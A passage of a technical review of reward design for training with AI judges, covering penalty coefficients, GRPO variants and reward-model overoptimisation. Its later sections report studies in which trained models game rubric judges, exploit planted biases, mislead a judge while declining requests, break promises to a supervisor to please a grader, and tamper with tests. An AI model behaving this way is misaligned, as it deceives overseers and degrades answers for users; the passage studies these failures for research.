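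The fall of 0.4 also shows a limitation of the hinge. The other three dimensions started at an average of about 3.5, so they could fall to 3.1 on average with little or no penalty.

### One critic and two penalties

It is hard to see how the division of the penalty could have affected the controller. Soft Actor-Critic uses two networks, called *critics*, to estimate long-run reward. Both estimate the same total, and training uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating it. Each critic takes both adjustments together and returns one number, and the controller changes each output in the direction that raises that number.

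If the trainer combines the two parts of the penalty into one reward, they add up to the original 0.16 whether the split is targeted (0.10 + 0.06) or uniform (0.08 + 0.08). The critic would then receive the same reward under both methods, so both would train the same controller, apart from chance.

The division matters only if the training algorithm keeps the parts separate. It could train a critic for each output, one on R minus the cut-off's share and the other on R minus the blend's share, or it could let each dimension's penalty change only the output it belongs to. Al Ridhawi and colleagues describe neither method. They write that each output receives only the penalties assigned to it, but they don't explain how the critic handles this. They also say that the controller needs no architectural changes, which seems to rule out extra critics. Without the code, readers can't tell whether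 the test compared two learning signals or two runs with the same one.

A single critic can, in principle, learn which output is responsible for a penalty, but 24 episodes give it little data, which is a good reason to want a mapping from penalties to outputs. If the penalties are strictly separate, though, a wrong mapping prevents learning, because a blend that causes poor risk calibration is never penalized for it. The reported improvement through the blend is easier to explain if the calibration penalty reached both outputs, although the penalties for routing and adaptation could also have caused it.

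*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models for safety and reasoning together, without deciding in advance which actions to blame. It calculates separately how each goal would change the model's parameters. If the safety change would harm reasoning, it removes the conflicting part. For example, if reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2), the safety change becomes (0, 2). For small steps, safety training then doesn't reduce reasoning performance.

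A hinge penalty couldn't use this method to protect the task reward, because enforcing a minimum score sometimes requires giving up task reward. The method could protect the dimensions that already score above θ, by removing any part of the penalty's effect that would lower them. This would address the damage that Al Ridhawi and colleagues attribute to uniform penalties, and nobody would have to decide which output was at fault, but it would require a reliable estimate of how each parameter change affects each score.

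## Setting the scaling coefficient

Al Ridhawi and colleagues chose a scaling coefficient λ of 0.15 after comparing it with five other values. For each value, they ran three full cycles on validation data and recorded the results after the third. The score column is the average across the three dimensions that started below the threshold.

| λ | Stability | Average score | Directional accuracy | One-day error |
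|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cycles | | 2.4 | 71% | 0.61% |
| 0.05 | Stable | 2.8 | 72% | 0.60% |
| 0.10 | Stable | 3.1 | 73% | 0.57% |
| 0.15 | Stable | 3.6 | 74% | 0.54% |
| 0.20 | Stable | 3.4 | 74% | 0.55% |
| 0.25 | Marginal | 3.0 | 72% | 0.58% |
| 0.30 | Unstable | 2.5 | 71% | 0.63% |

The researchers see three ranges for the coefficient. At 0.05 the task reward outweighs the penalty, between 0.10 and 0.20 forecasts and scores both improve, and from 0.25 upwards the controller's adjustments start to oscillate. They write that the results at 0.30 are worse than before the cycles. The error is worse, but directional accuracy is unchanged and the average score is slightly higher.

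They report no repeated runs or error bars for the sweep, and they don't say how they measured stability. Elsewhere they give the final one-day error a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, which is twice the difference in error between coefficients of 0.15 and 0.20. The sweep therefore can't show that 0.15 is better than 0.20. The overall shape is more convincing, because the error falls to a single minimum and then rises across six values.

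The sweep also helps address whether a quiet market alone raised the scores. If all six controllers ran over the same 120 days, they faced the same market, so calm conditions can't explain why their final scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.6. With only single runs, though, the difference could be due to chance.

The useful range of λ is narrow. Doubling λ from its best value made the forecasts worse than before. At the low end, 0.05 may have been too weak, or it may have needed more than the 30 epochs of training used for every value. A longer run would show which.

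### What 0.15 is relative to

λ converts points of judge score into task reward, so its value depends on the units of both. If a trainer multiplies the task reward by 10, λ has to rise from 0.15 to 1.5 to keep the same balance. In the March study, Al Ridhawi and colleagues calculated RMSE after rescaling each stock's price by its own average and standard deviation. Had they measured errors in dollars, the same forecasts would have produced different task rewards, and 0.15 would have been a stronger or weaker penalty.

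The paper describes the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.15, as subordinate to the main objective. The relevant comparison is with how much the task reward changes when the controller chooses differently. The penalty looks small at 0.16 against an average task reward of about −0.96, but adding a constant to every reward would change that average without changing which settings are best for this controller.

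The March study doesn't report that spread, but its results allow a rough estimate. With the cut-off and the blend held fixed, the system had an RMSE of 0.88 and a directional accuracy of 69%, which gives a task reward of about −1.04. With the controller it was −0.96, so training the controller had added about 0.08 of reward per day. The starting penalty was twice that, and a single point of risk calibration counted for about as much as all of that training (0.15 × 0.55). By this estimate, the penalty was not subordinate to the task reward. The estimate is crude because the fixed settings are not the worst ones and averages don't show differences between days.

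Good scores and good forecasts apparently didn't conflict here, since the task reward on the test data rose from about −0.97 to −0.87 after the cycles. If they had, a penalty this large could have done a lot of damage. When better behaviour doesn't reduce the task reward, any positive λ satisfies the exact-penalty condition, so the sweep mostly measures how quickly and steadily the controller learned. It gives little guidance on which λ to use when the two objectives conflict.

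In Soft Actor-Critic, the effect of λ also depends on the size of the bonus for randomness. If that size were constant, multiplying both the task reward and λ by 10 would still change training, because the bonus would matter less. The stock system avoids most of this problem by automatically adjusting the bonus to keep the controller's randomness near a target.

A more portable number than λ would be the ratio

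λ · (standard deviation of the weighted shortfall) / (standard deviation of the task reward)

measured over different actions in similar situations. If the weighted shortfall has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the task reward one of 0.05, a λ of 0.15 gives a ratio of 1.5, and the judge has more influence than the task. If the task reward has a standard deviation of 5, the ratio is 0.015 and the policy can all but ignore the judge.

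### How GRPO can cancel the coefficient

Soft Actor-Critic trains on the rewards as they are, whereas GRPO, which many trainers use for language models, rescales them first. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that response.

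Suppose four responses earn the same task reward R, and one of them has a weighted shortfall of v. The rewards are R, R, R and R − λv. Their average is R − λv/4 and their standard deviation is (√3/4)λv, so the advantages are

(λv/4) / (√3λv/4) = 0.58 for the three good responses

(−3λv/4) / (√3λv/4) = −1.73 for the other

λ has disappeared. The advantages are the same whether it is 0.001 or 1,000. (Some versions of GRPO use a slightly larger standard deviation, which gives 0.5 and −1.5, but λ cancels there too.) The size of the shortfall has disappeared as well, so a score just under the threshold counts as much as the worst possible score. In a group of 16, a single response with a shortfall gets an advantage of −3.87.

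λ matters again once the task rewards differ. In the next example, two of four responses are correct and earn 1, two are wrong and earn 0, and one of the correct responses has a weighted shortfall of 1.

| λ | Correct, with shortfall | Correct, no shortfall | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.10 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

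So lowering λ doesn't weaken the penalty on prompts where every response succeeds or every response fails. On those prompts, the judge's scores alone determine what the policy learns, and a policy that can't solve a problem still learns at full strength to raise its judge score. If four responses are equally good, but the judge gives three of them 3 and mistakenly gives the fourth 2.9, training discourages the fourth as strongly as it would a very bad response.

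Removing the division by the standard deviation would make λ work as intended, with advantages of λv/4 and −3λv/4 in the first example, but it can also keep a model from learning to satisfy one of its rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO* while training a small language model to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls but never learned the format. On the benchmark, an average of 0% of its outputs over five runs had the right format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

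### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, who released their method, GDPO, at Nvidia in January 2026, have a different objection to GRPO, which is that it loses information by adding up the rewards before normalising them. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, the better response gets the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. A response that wins on both rewards then gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward.

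A weight has to come after the first normalisation. Multiplying a reward by w beforehand multiplies both its deviation from the average and its standard deviation by w, and the two cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore weight the normalised advantages:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

For a hinge penalty, the trainer would normalise the task reward and each dimension's negative shortfall separately, then multiply each dimension's result by λw_d. If λw_d is 0.1, three of the four responses with equal task rewards get 0.058 and the other gets −0.173, before the batch rescaling. The rescaling would cancel λ again only if, within every prompt in the batch, all responses had the same task reward.

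However, when only one response in a group falls short, a shortfall of 0.1 still produces the same advantage as a shortfall of 2. This undermines the main reason for choosing a linear hinge, which is to penalise worse behaviour more. λ also now relates standard deviations, which vary from prompt to prompt, so the exact-penalty condition no longer applies directly.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. On tool calling, it raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for the smaller of two models and from 39.2% to 40.9% for the larger. In a second set of experiments, three models trained on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

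| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, between 71% and 92% of the answers exceeded the length limit. GRPO and GDPO both shortened the answers but somewhat reduced accuracy, with a smaller drop under GDPO. On easier mathematics tests, the two larger models did slightly better with GRPO in several cases.

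All these rewards came from programs, but Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same normalisation to scores from language-model judges in *BalCapRL*. They trained models at Apple to describe images, with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and quality of language, and found that this normalisation worked better than GRPO. Their rewards had no threshold, so they didn't face the problem of tiny shortfalls.

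Even when the weight is correctly placed, changing it may not change the policy. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with the weight on length at 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.5 barely changed the share of AIME answers that ran over the limit. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, under both methods. They argue that the policy masters length first at almost any weight because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. An exact penalty is just as insensitive to its coefficient once the coefficient is large enough.

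Their solution was to give the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight loosened the limit gradually, as a trainer would expect. If a hinge penalty applied only to correct answers, however, a policy could escape it by answering incorrectly. The safe version uses the capped-reward form of the hinge and gives the reward, min(s, θ), only to responses that succeed at the task.

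### A different diagnosis

With a hinge penalty, the trainer has defined R' as the quantity to maximise, so two responses with the same R' are equally good by definition. GRPO can give them equal advantages even if their combinations of rewards differ. Liu and colleagues treat this as a fault, but it's hard to see why it should be one here. GDPO can rank the two responses differently, which means it no longer maximises R'.

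Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, published in September, leave the total alone and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances, so a reward that varies over a large range dominates it. In one of their examples, a single reward supplies 91% of the total, and two smaller rewards that move closely together hardly affect the result. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

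advantage = (total reward − group average) / √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

Each reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, and a reward that doesn't vary within the group counts as zero. In the example with four equal task rewards, only the penalty varies. If the trainer treats the penalty as one component, the denominator is 1 and the advantages are λv/4 and −3λv/4. The advantages still depend on λ, the weights and the size of the shortfall. But the size of the training updates again varies with the scale of the rewards, which ordinary GRPO prevents automatically.

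The formula produces enormous advantages when the task reward and the judge penalty are most strongly opposed. Suppose only one of four responses is correct, and it is also the only one with a shortfall. The task reward and the penalty then have a correlation of −1, so the correlations add up to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the denominator shrinks to the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A trainer could avoid this by setting a reasonable lower limit on the denominator.

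Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven weighted rewards, including ones for running without errors, passing every test and resembling a reference solution. The table shows the average share of problems the models solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
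| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO hardly differs from GRPO except in the largest model, so its advantage in the Nvidia experiments doesn't carry over to every set of rewards. CorrGRPO performs best at every size, but some of the gaps are small and the table has no error bars. Its largest gain is on the benchmark closest to the training data, where the 7B model solved 55 of 228 problems, compared with 36 under GRPO. However, its programs ran without errors less often (81% against 86%).

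CorrGRPO with a limited denominator looks like the better starting point for a hinge penalty, because it keeps the objective that the trainer wrote down. Nobody has published a test of either method with a hinge penalty.

### Letting the coefficient change during training

A trainer can also fix the result and let λ vary. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for chatbots. It uses one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harm, c, and looks for the most helpful policy whose average harm is no higher than a limit d. As Pandit and colleagues describe it, the method turns this into a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

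average of r − λ(c − d)

Training then alternates between the policy and λ. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the standard form of the procedure:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers.
2. The training algorithm takes one or more steps that raise r − λc, with the usual KL penalty.
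3. The trainer estimates the new policy's average harm.
4. λ becomes max(0, λ + η · (average harm − d)), where η is a step size.
5. The procedure starts again with the new λ.

λ goes up when the policy's harm is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and goes down, possibly to zero, when harm is below it. With judge scores, the update for a dimension would be max(0, λ_d + η(θ − average score)). Each dimension would have its own coefficient, so the procedure would also set the dimension weights.

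The Lagrangian has no corner at the limit, so as long as λ is positive, the policy keeps earning reward for reducing harm even when it is well within the limit. Only a falling λ stops this, which can make training swing back and forth. Suppose an assistant's average clarity score can range from 2 to 5, each added point lowers task reward by 0.3, the threshold is 3 and η is 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that the policy adapts fully to every new λ.

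| Round | λ | Best average score | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 |

The fourth round is the same as the first. The score averages exactly 3 over the cycle, but no policy in the cycle scores 3, and the trainer has to release one of them. With a hinge and λ fixed at 0.35, the score would have moved to 3 and stopped there.

Real policies move in small steps and the KL penalty dampens the swings, but small steps alone don't remove them. Li and colleagues analyse a simple problem in which one quantity is updated to raise an objective and the other to lower it, as the policy and λ are. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), where a depends on the step size. If a is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per update and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 updates. They propose an *optimistic* update, which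 predicts where the policy and λ are heading and then corrects both. They prove that the final policy converges to the best one if the policy is unrestricted, and to somewhere near it if the policy is a neural network.

### The case for a fixed coefficient

Pandit and colleagues object to Safe RLHF on similar grounds. They argue that an adjustable λ makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training. They also object that Safe RLHF doesn't protect every individual response, but the same criticism applies to their own method, whose training objective also limits average harm. They replace the Lagrangian with a hinge and keep λ constant.

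They tested their method with λ varying between 3 and 10 during training, and again with λ fixed at 30. With the varying λ, nearly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) scored as safe. With λ fixed at 30, all of them did, but many became much less helpful.

This comparison doesn't show that a fixed coefficient is better than an adjustable one, because the fixed value was at least three times as large, and a stronger penalty would produce the same result whether it was fixed or adjustable. A fair comparison would include a fixed λ of 10, or an adjustable one that could rise to 30. Another limitation is that the safety scores came from the classifier that supplied the penalty in training. In the main experiment, this classifier passed 898 responses, and human experts judged 56 of them, or about 6%, to be unsafe.

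The comparison with Safe RLHF itself has a similar problem. Human raters preferred the new method's responses for harmlessness, with a win rate of 59%. But Pandit and colleagues changed both the model that scores harm and the treatment of λ, and they leave separating the two effects to future work.

The better argument for a fixed λ is that it limits the damage a bad judge can do. In the stock study, six scores of 1 would reduce the controller's reward by 0.15 × 2 × 3.49, or about 1.05, and no judge error could reduce it by more. A fixed λ also keeps the objective the same throughout training, which makes a failed run easier to diagnose. But someone has to find the value by trial and repeat the search whenever the task reward changes scale. Pandit and colleagues also chose their value after trying several.

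### The case for an adjustable one

With an adjustable λ, the designer only has to set a target, such as an average clarity score of at least 3, which is easier than deciding how much task reward a point of clarity is worth. An adjustable λ can also follow changes during training. If the policy gets better at its task and the rewards at stake grow, a λ that was once large enough may become too small, and the update will raise it.

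Adjusting λ during training is risky when the judge is fallible. Suppose a judge never gives more than 2.8 on some dimension, however good the work is. With a threshold of 3 and η at 0.1, λ rises by at least 0.02 at every update. After 1,000 updates it has grown by at least 20, and training is reducing the policy's task performance in pursuit of a score it can't reach. The opposite error is harder to notice. If the policy learns to get higher scores from the judge without improving, the average passes the threshold, λ falls, and the training record looks like that of a successful run.

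An upper limit on λ would contain the first problem. If λ stays at the limit, the trainer also learns that the threshold is out of reach, that the judge is too harsh, or that meeting the requirement reduces task reward more than expected. Al Ridhawi and colleagues already use a simple version of this by applying the penalty only after a poor cycle, so the coefficient effectively switches between 0 and 0.15. When the judge is noisy and the scale of the task reward is uncertain, adjusting λ slowly between zero and a modest maximum seems safer than using a large fixed value or an unlimited update.

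## Judge scores that rise while quality does not

Training on a judge's scores teaches a policy to earn higher scores, and better behaviour is only one way to do that. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975: statistical patterns in an economy tend to break down once a government uses them for control. In machine learning, the effect is called *overoptimisation*. Training against an imperfect measure at first raises both the measured reward and the quality it is meant to track, but past some point the reward keeps rising while quality falls.

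Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. They needed more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a policy then trained against one of them. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the policy simply wrote n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the formula

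gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the smaller model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning the decline was slower. A KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

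Simple random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing high scores then partly means choosing lucky ones, and the share of any gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. For quality to fall, the scores have to be wrong in a more systematic way. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to unusual responses. For example, if longer answers were better in all the examples a reward model learned from, it may keep scoring longer ones higher past the point where length helps. They also describe a worse possibility, in which the policy manipulates whatever is scoring it, but they did not expect that from the models of 2022.

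Better data raises the limit only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. In their experiments, the growth with M fitted this pattern closely. A judge that works from a written rubric has no M, so the formula can't tell its user when to stop.

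### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), researchers at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a training judge marked whether the answer met each criterion. For each subject, the researchers trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as reference judges and kept their verdicts out of the reward. An answer earned reference credit for a criterion only if all three marked it as met.

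The *exploitation rate* measures hacking. The training judge's verdicts are compared every 25 training steps to find the criteria it has newly passed, and the rate is the share of these, by rubric weight, that all three reference judges reject. If the training judge newly passes 100 equally weighted criteria and all three reference judges reject the same 39, the rate is 39%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
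|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False passes among all verdicts, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| False passes among all verdicts, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

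The first four rows describe the judges on answers from the untrained model. One judge was wrong about one verdict in six on those answers. After training, two thirds of the medical answers it newly passed were rejected by every reference judge.

The rate can rise without hacking. A noisy judge passes some criteria by accident at every check, and when real improvement slows, those accidents make up more of the new passes. With 40 accidental passes per check, the rate would climb from 40% to 67% if genuine passes fell from 60 to 20, even if the policy had learned no tricks. But accidental passes come and go, so they wouldn't accumulate. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, and that gap is better evidence of hacking than the rate.

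Training with the weak judge improved the policy at first, then made it slightly worse. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. (The reported loss is 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from the scores is 19%.) The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, but more than half of the run was wasted or mildly harmful.

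Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% under the weak judge in medicine and rose by about 25 points. The researchers could run each configuration only once, so these similar results give some reassurance that the rise was not due to chance.

Some of the strong judge's apparent errors, the 15% to 28% of new passes that the panel rejected, may be the panel's own mistakes. The researchers compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a measure of agreement that runs to 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored within that range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5.

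### How the judges went wrong

The researchers collected 53,447 false passes from the four runs and had language models sort them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that supplied only some of the several things the criterion asked for. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim that lacked the explanation the criterion required. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or made a related point, but didn't make the specific point required.

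The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This suggests that the policies learned to write answers that look roughly right on a quick read, rather than exploiting a weakness specific to GPT-4o-mini, and that a better judge makes the same kinds of errors less often.

### A stopping signal from the policy

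Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculated how probable those same answers would be if the policy saw only the question. The *self-internalization gap* is

Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

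per token. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes with the rubric in front of it.

Within each of the four runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judges, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then stalled or reversed, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end.

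A trainer could use this signal without an outside judge. However, the comparison is with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so the signal would not detect a problem if the policy were faithfully learning a bad rubric. The method also needs a policy that can read a rubric, which rules out the stock controller.

### A rubric that leaves things out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. To separate this problem from judge error, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy scored lower.

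| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

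Longer answers also contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger proportion of false claims (−0.01).

The 78.4% is probably too high, though. The judges without rubrics were still instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Training had moved the policy toward roughly that kind of answer. People might have been more forgiving, but the comparison used only language models.

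The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained policy's overall rating was 4.41 against 4.64 for the untrained model. The researchers link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the judges didn't see them when giving these ratings, so the smaller drop in ratings must be due to the questions themselves.

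### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows which of a judge's many preferences a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a preference of their own. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum and tracked the two parts separately.

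The experiments tested four features (particular words, a particular output format, a certain tone, and self-praise) on two sets of prompts, one on following instructions and one on health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to get the bonus while the normal score stalled or fell. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in good answers divided by the odds of finding it in poor ones, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

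| Prompts | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Hacking mostly began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature along with the good answer, before the policy has learned to exploit the bonus itself. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and how often the policy initially produced each feature may matter just as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that this initial frequency explains the two combinations in which no hacking appeared.

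On IFBench, a separate benchmark, all the instruction-following policies that hacked scored between 23.7% and 27.3%, below the untrained model's 31.7%. The policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3%. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policies that exploited word choice and tone still improved slightly on the untrained model, scoring 44.4 and 43.2, but the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1.

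A bonus of 0.5 is large if normal scores run from 0 to 1, as they seem to, and most real biases are presumably smaller. However, the link between the odds ratio and the start of hacking also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.

Wang and colleagues then gave a language-model agent the training logs without the separate scores and asked it to find where the hacking began. The agent compared early answers with late ones and was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Since all six runs contained hacking, this test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

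### Judges that reason, and what fooled them

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to fool. Their experiments at Meta used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some reasoning first and others scoring immediately, and used each to train several policies. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

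| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 8B, reasoning, without the reference judge's reasoning to learn from | 0.86 | Fell as hacking set in |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose to very high levels |
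| 8B, reasoning, taught from the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Rose to very high levels |

Agreement before training barely predicted how training turned out. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to hacking, while one of those with the lowest led to excellent scores. Bigger non-reasoning judges only delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers. The most successful policy, which started from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline the user's request and add text that misled the judge about what a good answer would have been. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still gave high scores.

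The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of several far stronger models. Policies trained from two other models scored lower there, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

Gao and colleagues had not expected this manipulation from the models of 2022, and a small model learned it in about a thousand training steps. The model need not have intended to deceive, because reinforcement learning samples many variations and reinforces those that score well.

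The result also weakens the usual safeguard of checking a policy with a separate reference judge. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like the reference judge, so they probably shared its blind spots, and a policy that exploited those would score well with both. Hacking was visible when the training judge was less similar to the reference judge. In the Scale AI experiments, the panel's models came from three companies and visibly disagreed with the weak judge, but no panel of language models could rule out an exploit that works on all of them.

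### Policies that pursue the grader

The policies above learned particular tricks, but a model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training.

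Researchers trained copies of an early and a late version of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents described OpenAI's automated grader as rewarding task completion at any cost and its leadership as wanting honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and keeping the promise meant failing the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

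The same thing happened with trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, so better absorption of the documents probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b in a way that led it to tamper with the tests that checked its code. In one of the style tests, the original model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points when it believed that the grader preferred a style, while the cheating model's shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to only 15.

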